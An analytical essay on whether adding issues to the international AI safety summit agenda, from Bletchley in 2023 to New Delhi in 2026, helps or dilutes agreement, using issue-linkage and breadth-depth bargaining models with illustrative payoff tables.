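# Does widening an AI safety agenda with more issues help or hurt international agreement?

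## What widening the agenda means and how to tell whether it helps

International negotiations on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence began in November 2023, when the British government hosted a two-day summit at Bletchley Park. Its narrow agenda covered the harm that the most capable general-purpose models might do through deliberate misuse or loss of human control. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, agreed to a non-binding declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Later summits took on more subjects. Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026 (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026), which is also non-binding and has seven themes, from workforce training to energy efficiency.

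More than three times as many countries signed the wider text. People arguing about the AI summits often fail to separate whether countries signed because the text was wider from whether they promised anything by signing. Agenda widening means adding issues to a negotiation, whether or not negotiators trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another. Its defenders expect it to bring more states into serious commitments on catastrophic risk, the risk that advanced AI causes mass death or escapes human control. Its critics expect dilution, a loss of depth or precision on one issue because negotiators added others.

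### Four things that go by the name of widening

Negotiators can trade across issues through issue linkage, which makes agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another. For example, a state might accept inspections of its data centres only if it also receives advanced chips. A side payment is any money, technology or access that a state receives in return for its agreement. A package deal settles several issues together, so that each state must accept all or none of them. Unbundling means taking one issue out of the package to settle it alone.

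The AI summits have produced more proposals that could lead to such trades than actual trades. Before the New Delhi meeting, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) set out benefits that India could offer to poorer countries: credits for computing time, multilingual models, training for officials, and a clause committing signatories to open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone may download) and responsible licensing. Safety standards would be built into the offer. But the proposal has no condition that would make it issue linkage, such as giving a country computing time only after it accepts the standards, or having the United States open its models only to governments that back limits on dangerous ones.

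In New Delhi, the participants added issues without trading concessions between them. The declaration has seven separate themes, and under each the participants note or recognise a voluntary charter, platform or set of principles. No country's position on energy efficiency depends on what another country accepts about security. A government that cared only about workforce training could endorse the whole text without losing anything.

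Changing the frame keeps the same list of issues but changes the reason for caring about one of them. In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) objected to the common view that safety slows development and presented it as a condition of lasting innovation. They cited the 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies, which by their account cost the country about 2.4% of its annual GDP. The issue is still the security of AI systems, but this frame gives a finance minister a reason to care about it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues explored another frame, in which safety is like a stable climate because everyone benefits and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Securitisation also changes the frame, by presenting an issue as a threat to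 survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures.

Inviting more states is also different from widening the agenda. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the summit, and the agenda did not change. Higher attendance does not necessarily give participants more say, either. Alanoca and Okolo (2026) report in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* that the New Delhi summit recorded 600,000 participants, compared with about 100 at Bletchley, but that its organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended.

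These changes tend to happen together. The New Delhi summit added issues, adopted the language of "impact" and opened participation more widely, and its host had diplomatic weight of its own, so we can't attribute the 90 endorsements to the added issues alone.

### Five yardsticks

Participation is how many states join an agreement, and which ones. For catastrophic risk, which states join matters most, because a few frontier states (those whose companies build the most capable systems, today chiefly the United States and China) control most of what an agreement would have to restrain. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) calls a global agreement without these two a "non-starter". By this measure the wider 2026 text gained nothing, since both had already signed the narrower 2023 one. The 2026 list of endorsers is longer, but Nigeria and Türkiye, which joined in 2023, do not appear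 on it.

Depth is how far an agreement requires states to act differently from how they would have acted without it. The definition comes from *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), which applies it to treaties that reduce jointly harmful behaviour such as tariffs or pollution. If *c* is the level of that behaviour without a treaty and *t* is the level the treaty allows, depth is *c* − *t*. A treaty that limits a country's emissions to 90 units has a depth of 10 if the country would otherwise have emitted 100, and a depth of zero if it would have cut them to 90 anyway.

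Nobody observes *c*. Downs and colleagues suggested estimating it from the situation on the day of signature, or by projecting the trend before it, and admitted that both methods are crude. They are even cruder for AI, because a company's normal practice can change within months. A promise to test models before release has depth only for developers who would otherwise have skipped the tests, and outsiders may be unable to tell which developers those are.

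Precision is the degree to which rules define without ambiguity the conduct that they require, authorise or forbid. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) separated it from obligation (whether a rule is legally binding) and delegation (whether third parties have authority to interpret and apply it). Rules can combine the three in any mixture. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was legally binding but consisted mostly of general exhortations, while the 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security was moderately precise but not legally binding. They also pointed out that a conference declaration could have exactly the same content as a treaty. Being voluntary therefore does not by itself make the two AI declarations empty, but both are loosely worded. The Bletchley signatories encouraged "context-appropriate transparency and accountability", and those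 in New Delhi recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

Compliance, meaning whether states do what they promised, is easy to misread, though it looks like the most natural test. Some scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues replied with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district without cuts. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless, without considering that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose which commitments to make, so a perfect compliance record may mean only that they signed nothing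 difficult.

They illustrate this with a numerical model of two states that would each charge 100 percent tariffs without a treaty. Each state gains by cheating while the other complies, so the treaty survives only if a cheater would lose more from retaliation than it gained by cheating. As the required tariff cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. If next period's gains are worth 95 percent of today's, two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the direction matters for AI because the more a commitment requires of a frontier state, the more enforcement it needs. A long list of signatories doesn't provide that enforcement unless some of them can punish cheating enough to deter it.

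Durability is whether an agreement outlasts a change of government, a new summit host or a new generation of models. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* reports that no framework exists for tracking deliverables from one summit to the next, which makes durability hard to observe. There are still some signs. For example, the early summits commissioned an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, but Chatham House noted that the United States was not backing it by February 2026.

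A count of signatures measures only the first half of participation, and it can rise because the other measures fall. A text that requires nothing gives governments no reason to refuse, so the 90 endorsements in New Delhi could mean either that the new themes attracted countries or that the softer wording removed their objections. Even binding treaties don't guarantee results. The commentary *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* draws on research by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties outside trade and finance had often missed their intended outcomes, and that enforcement mechanisms were the adjustable feature most likely to improve them.

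### The argument for a broad coalition

Most countries have had no part in the prominent AI governance initiatives outside the United Nations. The UN advisory body on AI examined seven of these initiatives in its report *Governing AI for Humanity* and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. Seven countries belonged to all of them. Slides published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, list these as Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, the members of the G7.

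A government with no frontier developer on its territory has little to offer in a negotiation about frontier models. If the agenda is narrow, it also has little to gain that its voters would notice, and it may fear that safety rules will delay its access to the technology. Podar, Baffour and colleagues, young advocates from the Encode network, wrote *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* ahead of the 2025 Paris summit. The report gives three possible reasons why Global South countries were missing from the earlier summits: the hosts did not invite them, they lacked the officials and money to contribute, or the agenda left out their concerns. Widening the agenda addresses only the third. A country with no officials to send gains nothing from more topics and may be worse off, since it needs more people to follow them.

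Podar and colleagues' first reason why Washington and Beijing should care who stays away is regulatory arbitrage, the practice of moving an activity to wherever the rules are weakest. In the 1980s and 1990s, companies in rich countries shipped toxic waste to poor ones with weaker environmental laws, until governments responded with the Basel Convention. AI companies could do the same with risky systems. The analogy is weaker for training a model than for selling or running one, because training takes an enormous data centre and is harder to move. Their other comparison is the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, in which one country's lax oversight made more than 300,000 children ill and led 24 countries to impose bans.

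On legitimacy, Podar and colleagues expect governments to dismiss rules they had no hand in writing as Western-centric or neo-colonial, and to comply less. Their example is the UN's Global Compact for Migration. The United States was among the countries that withdrew from it, so the example supports a more general point, that an agreement suffers when it loses reluctant states of any kind, including rich ones.

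Wiaterek and colleagues made the more ambitious claim that safety and development have never been in conflict. They expect AI failures to do the most harm in states with the least capacity to absorb it, and they think technology transfer fails when it ignores local risks. The Philippines, for example, spent over $2 billion on the Bataan nuclear plant, which never operated. If they are right, poorer countries have their own reasons to want safety commitments, and winning their support doesn't require concessions on other issues. But their argument supports a better framing of safety much more than it supports adding a separate chapter on, say, economic growth.

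Members of the coalition may not even need to share a reason for supporting a measure. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrowed from legal theory the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a measure while disagreeing about why it is right. They proposed that two camps of AI researchers, one worried about present harms and the other about long-term ones, could back the same policies. The idea applies fairly well to governments. One government may want independent testing of AI models because it fears engineered pathogens, and another because it fears faulty software in its hospitals, but both can vote for a testing laboratory.

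Stix and Maas acknowledged that such agreements can be brittle, because the parties' reasons for agreeing may diverge when circumstances change, and that they may serve only as a stopgap. The parties may also settle on principles too vague to guide anyone. The method depends on agreeing to a specific measure, such as the laboratory, that all sides would recognise once it was in place. If they agree only on "trustworthy AI", they can reach a deal at once without committing to any action.

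### The argument that breadth dilutes

While the New Delhi summit was under way, Chatham House called it "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas". Safety and security, which had once defined the meetings, now competed for attention with promises to spread ever more powerful AI. Political capacity is limited, because a summit lasts a few days, most foreign ministries have few people who understand frontier models, and a head of government can press a counterpart on only one or two points. Work on energy efficiency therefore leaves less capacity for safety.

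Vague themes also have an advantage over hard ones because a host wants a declaration to show at the end. AI literacy is uncontroversial, whereas a clause on halting a dangerous training run would need weeks of work and might still fail. If both are on the agenda, negotiators short of time can agree on AI literacy and announce success. Failure to agree on the clause would be more visible on a narrow agenda.

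New issues also bring new opponents. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) compared three possible scopes for the meetings. They thought that adding the opportunities of advanced AI to its risks could attract more participants without losing focus. They expected that adding general problems such as misinformation would bring in a much larger group of technology companies and draw the talks into disputes like the one over social media regulation. A government that would have accepted model testing might then reject the text over content moderation. Under a consensus rule, where a text passes only if no participating state objects, that government can also block the testing clause or demand concessions for letting it through.

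Breadth can also blur responsibility. Blomquist and colleagues warned that wide cooperation must not reduce the accountability of the leading developers and states. They also cited economist Mancur Olson's idea of a privileged group, whose members have enough resources and enough to gain that they will supply a public good whatever everyone else does. If the frontier states are such a group, they can start without the other signatories. Blomquist and colleagues doubted that great powers acting separately would be enough, since their competition might speed up the race. That is a reason to seek agreement between the two powers, which is a much smaller task than getting 90 signatories to agree. In an update, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) again recommended a separate track for frontier AI, so that wider engagement would not crowd it out.

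Bletchley is the dilution argument's best example, but it also weakens the argument, because its narrow agenda did not produce a deep or precise commitment either. Some of what critics blame on New Delhi's crowded agenda may come from the rivalry between the United States and China, which Chatham House itself described as bitter and which would have existed even if the summit had had one theme instead of seven. The longer agenda also did not satisfy everyone it might have pleased. Alanoca and Okolo, who wanted more about solidarity and social impact, complained that the summits had never made these central and had now sidelined them in favour of innovation and national champions.

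Whether adding an issue helps depends on the issue, the parties and the decision rule, so either argument could be right about a particular negotiation. Offering access to computing power might win a country's vote for safety testing, while a clause on content moderation might lose it. An offer that persuades Kenya may not interest the United States, or may annoy it if it has to pay. A new opponent can block an agreement that requires consensus, but is a smaller problem if willing states can conclude the treaty without it.

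## Models of trading one issue against another

Adding an issue can make agreement possible when two states want different things and neither can pay the other to agree. Tollison and Willett (1979) made this argument in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*. Most publicised cases of linkage at the time looked coercive, and they observed that countries with bargaining power or a veto in one area had mostly tried to extend it into others. Drawing on the economics of exchange, they proposed that two governments can both gain by trading concessions, just as two people with different tastes can both gain by trading goods.

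Willett (1980), in *Some Aspects of the Public-Choice Approach to International Economic Relations*, argued that pairing issues can help when an agreement would benefit the states in total but leave one of them worse off. The winner could compensate the loser with a side payment. Where that isn't feasible, negotiators can pair the issue with another on which the gains and losses run the other way. Because negotiating is expensive, Willett generally wanted governments to take up issues in order of their likely benefit relative to their cost, but saw such pairs as a reason to depart from that order.

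### A deal that works with two issues and fails with three

The payoffs in this example are fictional. A frontier state wants other countries to adopt testing and reporting rules so that developers can't escape scrutiny by moving abroad. An adopting state, which uses advanced AI but doesn't build it, would have to pay for inspectors and wait longer for new products. It wants access to computing power, which the frontier state would rather keep for its own companies.

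| | Frontier state | Adopting state |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and reporting rules | +5 | −2 |
| Compute access | −2 | +5 |
| Rules and compute together | +3 | +3 |
| Labour clause | −4 | +1 |
| All three together | −1 | +4 |

If the issues were negotiated separately, the adopting state would refuse the rules and the frontier state would refuse to share compute. If they sign both together, each gains 3, although neither has changed its mind about either issue. A cash payment could also have secured agreement on the rules. The rules are worth 5 to the frontier state and leave the adopting state worse off by 2, so any payment between 2 and 5 would benefit both. Linkage is useful because a legislature that would never vote to send cash to a foreign government may still approve a supply of computing time.

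Now suppose the adopting state asks for a clause on compensating workers who lose their jobs to AI. The clause is worth 1 to the adopting state but lowers the frontier state's total by 4, to −1, so the frontier state leaves. The adopting state hoped to raise its gain from 3 to 4 but ends up with nothing.

This deal fails because the labour clause takes more from one state than that state gains from the rest of the package, not because the deal covers too many issues. If a different third clause reduced the frontier state's gain by 2 and raised the adopting state's by 4, their gains would be 1 and 7, and both would still sign. Both states could even accept the labour clause if the adopting state gave back more than 1, perhaps by accepting less compute. But they would then divide a total gain of 3, instead of the 6 they could divide without the clause.

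Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, studied the issues and parties as variables that negotiators can change. Adding or removing an issue can create or enlarge a zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. It can also shrink or destroy that zone, or let a powerful party take more for itself. Sebenius warned that complexity, transaction costs and the need for information could upset these calculations. The swap in the table above looks easy because both states' payoffs are given. A real negotiator has to guess how much the other side values each issue, and each government has a reason to exaggerate how much it gives up by conceding.

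Sebenius later wrote a book on the Law of the Sea negotiations, where the parties had to agree on how to finance deep seabed mining. They reached a sophisticated agreement, and by his account the differences in their values, expectations and attitudes to risk helped by giving them more to trade. The United States then abruptly rejected the result, which shows that a package can satisfy most parties and still lose a very important state.

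### Keeping the bargain afterwards

A swap can also fail after everyone has signed. Once the adopting state has written testing rules into its law, the frontier state may be tempted to stop supplying compute, and no world authority can make it continue. As in Downs and colleagues' tariff model, only the threat of retaliation deters it from doing so. But states that deal with each other on several issues can also punish cheating on one issue by ending cooperation on another.

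The idea comes partly from research on companies. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, examined how firms that meet in several markets can keep prices high, because a firm that undercuts its rival in one market risks a price war in all of them. McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, had already analyzed several repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. Linking the games could make cooperation possible in some games where it would not be rational if they were played separately.

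The basic condition compares one gain with a stream of losses. Let *D* be the one-time gain from cheating, *C* the value of cooperation in each period, and *δ* (between 0 and 1) the weight that a government gives to the next period relative to this one. If cheating ends cooperation for good, the cheater loses *δC* in the next period, *δ²C* in the one after, and so on. These losses add up to [*δ*/(1 − *δ*)]·*C*, so cooperation on issue *i* holds if

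*D*ᵢ ≤ [*δ*/(1 − *δ*)]·*C*ᵢ

*Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão 2002) defines *δ* by combining a government's patience with the probability that the relationship will last another period. Both may be low for AI. A minister may expect to lose office soon, or may think that the next generation of models will make the agreement obsolete. The future losses from cheating are worth four times *C* when *δ* is 0.8, but only *C* when *δ* is 0.5.

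Suppose two states link their commitments, so that cheating on one ends cooperation on both. A state that intends to cheat then has no reason to keep either commitment, so it will cheat on both. The linked agreement holds only if the total gain from cheating is no greater than the total future loss. The next table uses made-up numbers, the same for both states, with *δ* at 0.8.

| Commitment | Gain from cheating (*D*) | Value per period (*C*) | Future loss (4 × *C*) | Result |
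|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training limits | 10 | 2 | 8 | Fails |
| Incident reporting | 2 | 2 | 8 | Holds |
| Chip supply | 8 | 2 | 8 | Just holds |
| Training limits linked to incident reporting | 12 | 4 | 16 | Both hold |
| Training limits linked to chip supply | 18 | 4 | 16 | Both fail |

A cheater on incident reporting would lose more than it gains, 8 against 2. For training limits, the loss from cheating is 2 less than the gain, and linking them to incident reporting makes up the difference. *Linkage Politics* (Lohmann 1997) describes this as surplus credibility on one issue spilling over to another that has a deficit. Lohmann extends the idea to domestic politics, where breaking a promise at home can trigger a breakdown abroad, and vice versa. She also finds conditions under which governments do better by keeping domestic and international issues separate.

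The chip supply agreement barely holds on its own, so it has no spare enforcement power to support training limits. Linking the two destroys the chip agreement without saving the training limits. Limão's first proposition shows when this can happen. If states can choose how much to commit to on each issue, linkage never reduces what they can achieve, because the threat of punishment on both issues is at least as painful as the threat of punishment on one. They could keep the chip agreement and drop the training limits. They lose both only if a package deal forbids them to drop either.

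Linking two weak commitments doesn't help either. With two issues like training limits, a cheater gains 20 and later loses 16, so the agreement fails by twice as much as with one. Spagnolo (1999), in *Essays on Managerial Incentives and Product-Market Competition*, recalled that Bernheim and Whinston started from a similar "irrelevance result". When firms and markets are identical and unit costs don't change with output, meeting in more markets gives firms no extra power to collude.

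It therefore helps to link a difficult safety commitment to an issue on which cheating gains little and cooperation is worth a lot. A vague declaration meets only the first condition. Nobody gains by breaking it, but nobody loses anything when it ends, so *D* and *C* are both about zero. If training limits were linked to a declaration on inclusive AI, the gain from cheating would still be 10 and the future loss would still be 8.

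Linking two issues can strengthen cooperation on one while weakening it on the other. Limão modelled two identical countries that negotiate over tariffs and over taxes on polluting production. If the two policies don't affect each other's value, linking them shifts enforcement power from one to the other without increasing the total. When tariffs are the easier policy to enforce, linkage leads to higher pollution taxes but also to somewhat higher tariffs. Close to free trade, a small tariff does hardly any economic harm and reduces the temptation to cheat on tariffs, which frees enforcement power for the pollution taxes. Total welfare rises, but people who buy imported goods pay more and may oppose the deal.

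Limão also cited laboratory evidence from Phillips and Mason, whose subjects cooperated more in one market and less in another when the two were linked. So if governments tie AI safety to a compute agreement that already works well, the compute agreement may be the one that weakens.

That trade-off doesn't arise when there was no cooperation on either issue to begin with. Limão discussed earlier work by Cesar and de Zeeuw in which two players each value a different issue. Neither issue can support cooperation alone, but linking them improves cooperation on both. The swap of testing rules for compute access is of this kind. If the payoffs recur every year, a frontier state that withheld compute would save 2 in the first year and then lose a package worth 3 a year. With *δ* at 0.8, the future loss is 12, well above the 2 saved, and the swap would hold even with *δ* as low as 0.4.

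### When cheating on one issue makes cheating on another more attractive

The sums above assume that cheating on two issues is worth the same as cheating on each separately. Spagnolo (1999), in *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, called such issues separable and found that linking them helps by moving spare enforcement to where it is needed. Linking helps more when the issues are substitutes, meaning that success on one makes a government value success on the other less, because it creates enforcement that neither issue had. A state that cheats on both then gains less than the sum of the two temptations, and one that is punished on both loses more than the sum of the two losses.

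If issues are complements, success on one makes success on the other more valuable, and linkage can hurt. For example, a government that secretly trains a forbidden model gains more if it can also hide the resulting accidents. Cheating on both training limits and incident reporting might then be worth 17 instead of 12, more than the future loss of 16, so the linked agreement would fail. But if training limits and chip supply were substitutes, cheating on both might be worth only 15 instead of 18, and the link between them, which failed in the table, would hold.

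This is a problem for AI agreements, because a single act of cheating would often break all the rules that seem to belong together. When issues are complements, Spagnolo suggests giving them to separate national agencies whose aims differ from the government's. For instance, an independent safety regulator might keep reporting accidents even if the defence ministry wanted them hidden.

Limão uses "complements" for the case where linkage helps, and he applies the word to the policies themselves, whereas Spagnolo applies it to the benefits. In Limão's model, a higher tariff makes a pollution tax more worthwhile, so a government that cheats by raising its tariff has less reason to cheat by cutting the tax. Both economists therefore found that linkage creates enforcement power when the gain from cheating on everything at once is smaller than the sum of the gains from cheating on each issue separately.

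Limão's favourable case also requires that pollution crosses borders, that governments care enough about the damage, and that import-competing industries are not too powerful. He inferred that linkage was unlikely to create enforcement for poor countries, which may give the damage little weight. The same doubt applies to AI if adopting states regard catastrophic risk as remote.

### Compulsory packages

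With three or more states, one can leave an agreement while the others continue without it. In *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, Conconi and Perroni (2001) distinguished the freedom to trade across issues from tie-in, a rule that countries must cooperate with the same partners on every issue or on none. They modelled three identical countries that trade with each other and share the same pollution, to test whether an agreement among all three on both trade and pollution would be stable under this rule.

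In one of their cases, trade matters a lot and each country receives 0.722 from full cooperation. Without tie-in, one country can leave the environmental agreement but stay in the trade agreement. It then receives 0.742, because the other two keep cutting pollution. The other two could punish it by ending their own cuts, but this would lower their payoff from 0.697 to 0.696, so the threat isn't credible. Under tie-in, the country would also lose trade cooperation if it left and would receive only 0.642, so it stays in both agreements.

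In another case, the countries trade little and tie-in has the opposite effect. Each country receives 0.907 under full cooperation. A country that leaves both agreements receives 0.923, because it loses little trade and still benefits from the others' cleaner production. The remaining two receive 0.866 each. Without tie-in, they could respond by ending their environmental cooperation and keeping their trade agreement. They would then receive 0.868 each, and the country that left would receive 0.859. Since that is less than it gets under full cooperation, the prospect of this response is enough to stop it from leaving. With tie-in, the remaining two cannot keep one agreement without the other. Abandoning both would reduce their payoffs to 0.863 each, so they keep both and the country that left goes unpunished.

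Conconi and Perroni ran the model with 190 combinations of two parameters. Tie-in changed the stability of full cooperation in 37 percent of them. It helped in nine-tenths of these and broke an otherwise stable agreement in the rest. These are shares of the settings they chose to try. The model can identify the conditions under which a package breaks, but only records of past negotiations can show how often those conditions occur. The results also depended on how countries divide their gains. When the model allowed side payments, tie-in made no difference in the case with a lot of trade.

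Despite the favourable count, Conconi and Perroni concluded that tie-in could help only with environmental problems that are small compared with the trade at stake, and that it was more likely to obstruct cooperation on a problem as broad as climate change. For governments that take catastrophic risk seriously, AI safety looks more like climate change than like a small environmental problem. These governments may want to keep the option of suspending one agreement to defend another.

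### Benefits that states can withhold

States can free-ride on a public good such as AI safety. A state that stays out of an agreement avoids its burdens but is still safer because others joined. The proposed solution is to link the public good to a club good, a benefit that members can keep from outsiders, so that a state that free-rides on safety loses that benefit.

Carraro and Marchiori, in *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations*, listed several earlier proposals for linking environmental protection to other issues. Barrett suggested linking it to trade liberalisation. Others suggested international debt swaps, or joint research, so that a country that refused to cooperate on pollution would lose access to new technology. Limão explained that trade is so useful for this because countries can refuse tariff cuts to an outsider, whereas when two countries reduce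 their greenhouse gas emissions, a third benefits whether or not it has done anything. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer includes a threat of trade restrictions.

Such proposals had usually assumed that issues would be linked. Carraro and Marchiori asked whether states would choose to link them. In their model, identical states first vote on whether to link a public good to a club good, which requires a unanimous vote. Each state then decides what to sign, and finally sets its policies. Linkage can bring more states into the public-good agreement, but no more than would have joined the club-good agreement alone. It may also leave the club smaller, so the club's members risk losing from the link.

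A state votes for linkage only if its worst result with the link is better than its best result without it. Suppose, again with fictional numbers, that ten states are considering a safety treaty and a compute-sharing club. Without a link, three would sign the treaty and all ten would join the club. The states outside the treaty would do best, getting 4 from the treaty and 6 from the club, for a total of 10. With a link, seven states sign, and each gets 7 from the stronger treaty and 5 from the smaller club, for a total of 12. If the three states outside do at least as well, all ten vote for the link. If the smaller club were worth only 2 to each member, the signatories' total would be 9 and the vote would fail.

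A government that now free-rides on safety will therefore gain from linkage only if the extra safety outweighs what it loses in the club. Carraro and Marchiori noted that the burden of negotiating on two issues at once would raise this threshold, while majority voting would lower it. Under a consensus rule, a single government that thinks catastrophic risk is negligible and likes the compute club as it is could block the link.

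Their condition is also easier to meet when outsiders can get less of the club's benefit, and the subjects on the widened AI agenda differ greatly in how far they allow this. Access to cloud computing is a good candidate because a provider can close an account as soon as a state stops complying. Chips are weaker because they keep working after delivery, so a supplier can withhold only the next shipment. Training for officials has the same problem, and open-weight models are an extreme case, since nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. A general statement on inclusion benefits outsiders and members equally, so adding one may please governments but can't give any of them a reason to keep a promise about safety.

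Withholding some benefits from outsiders would also put the members of a safety agreement at risk. For example, members could refuse to warn outsiders about a dangerous flaw in a widely used AI model, but if the outsiders then suffered an accident or an attack, the harm could spread to the members. The threat to withhold such a warning therefore has little credibility, for much the same reason that the two remaining countries in Conconi and Perroni's model would not give up their own pollution cuts.

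Competition between suppliers can also weaken a threat to withhold computing access. If the United States cut off a state for leaving the safety agreement and a Chinese company offered a replacement, the state would lose little by leaving. The threat would work much better if the United States and China agreed to withhold access together, but that requires some of the cooperation that the linkage was supposed to support.

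An offer of compute also influences the wrong states for some purposes. It may persuade an adopting state to accept testing rules, but it gives a frontier state no reason to limit its own training, and much of the depth of an agreement on catastrophic risk would come from that limit. To influence the United States or China, other governments would have to threaten to withhold something that the frontier states can't easily replace at home, such as access to a large market or the machines that make advanced chips.

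## Models of why more issues and more parties can weaken a text

When negotiators have nothing to trade, the easiest way to win a reluctant state's signature is to ask less of it. If every member must follow the same rule, that means asking less of everyone, so each new member gained this way reduces the agreement's depth.

### One rule for every member

Suppose five states are negotiating how many weeks of safety testing a developer must complete before releasing a powerful AI model. None of them requires any testing today. State A would accept at most 10 weeks, B 8, C 6, D 4 and E 1. Under a consensus rule, they can't agree on more than one week, because E would object. Even if A became willing to accept 20 weeks, the text would still require only one.

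| Members | Weeks required of each | Total across members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D and E | 1 | 5 |
| A, B, C and D | 4 | 16 |
| A, B and C | 6 | 18 |
| A and B | 8 | 16 |
| A alone | 10 | 10 |

Leaving out E more than triples the total, and also leaving out D raises it slightly further. Leaving out C as well lowers it, because the stricter rule no longer makes up for the lost member. But the total gives every state equal weight. If E were the United States or China, one week of testing there might prevent more harm than six weeks in each of the other states.

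Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, considered which states an agreement should admit, and in what order. In their model, members vote on a single level of cooperation, such as a pollution limit. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrated the model with eleven states, ordered from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most. If all eleven join and a simple majority decides, the sixth state's preferred limit wins, since five states want a stricter limit and five a looser one. If only the five that want the least pollution join, the third state's stricter limit wins. The same logic applies to the two-thirds majority that Downs and colleagues used. They expected large agreements that began with a few committed states to become deeper than those that began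 with many.

In the testing example, A, B and C could adopt six weeks and wait. D might become willing to join once its developers were already testing for six weeks to sell their models in the other three countries. Under the consensus rule, D could not then loosen the text without the founders' consent. If all five had started at one week, E could have used the same rule to stop the others from tightening the text. The order of joining can therefore affect the depth of an agreement even when the same states end up in it.

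Chacha and Nussipov make a similar argument about trade in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*. They argue that large groups have more varied preferences when they negotiate their first agreement, which discourages deep cooperation, and they expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements.

Starting small works only if the states outside become more willing to join over time. State E may instead come to prefer staying outside, where its developers can release models without delay while other countries do the testing.

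### Different duties for different members

Gilligan objected that the trade-off follows from the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. London, Slantchev and Stone had also assumed identical obligations when they reached a similar result with a very different model, in which a dominant power asks every state for the same percentage of its national income. Many treaties let obligations differ between members. The Montreal Protocol, for example, allowed the United States, Japan and Canada different levels of ozone-depleting substances.

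Suppose two states have agreed to strict limits on polluting a shared sea, and a third is reluctant to join them. Letting the first two pollute more would not persuade the third, because it wants to keep its own pollution high. All three would do better if the third made a smaller cut and the other two kept their strict limits.

In Gilligan's model, each state *i* prefers to pollute at level *z*ᵢ and would like every other state to emit nothing. If *x*ᵢ is its actual pollution, its payoff is −(*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)² minus the sum of the squares of the other states' pollution. One state proposes a list of members and a separate limit for each. If any invited state refuses, there is no treaty in that round and bargaining continues. If a member cheats, the others return to their old pollution levels for a period. The proposer therefore offers each state just enough to make it sign and comply.

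In one numerical example, four states would each emit 1 without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6.

| | Treaty among all five | Treaty without the fifth state |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of three other members | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Fifth state | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total pollution | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Including the fifth and most reluctant state makes the three ordinary members cut more, because its reduction is part of what they receive in return for their own. Without it, the proposer can't ask as much of them. The proposer pollutes slightly more in the larger treaty, but not enough to cancel the gain.

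The fifth state would still be better off outside, with a payoff of −0.55 instead of −0.74. It signs only because, in the model, no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts. Gilligan admitted this was a limitation, since most real treaties need only a certain number of ratifications. Giving states different duties can thus remove the need to dilute a treaty, but states are still tempted to free-ride.

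The trade-off also remains where members must share a single policy. A monetary union has one money supply, and before the euro, planners discussed letting a "hard core" of countries go first. The European Community's common external tariff forced some members to raise their duties on frozen chicken, and the United States retaliated. Gilligan suggested that the European Union may have later shifted from common standards towards mutual recognition, in which members accept each other's rules, to escape the trade-off as membership grew.

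If each of the five states in the testing example promised the most it would accept, the total would be 29 weeks, compared with 18 under the best uniform rule. An AI agreement could also give states different kinds of duties, with frontier states testing models before release and other states reporting accidents involving the systems they use. States without frontier developers would have no testing to do, so adding fifty of them need not shorten the testing period. Their reports might even improve the tests by showing how models fail in hospitals or power grids that the developers never see.

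This answers much of the case against including adopting states, but it doesn't settle what the frontier states would demand of each other. The United States might accept strict testing only if Chinese developers faced the same delay, and China might set the same condition for American developers. Both would then insist on a uniform rule, which would be only as strict as the less willing of the two would accept.

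Under a consensus rule, adopting states could also block duties that apply only to others. An adopting state might object to testing because it delays products, or threaten to object unless it gets computing power. Negotiators would have to decide which states count as frontier states, and a state close to the threshold would have a reason to stay just below it.

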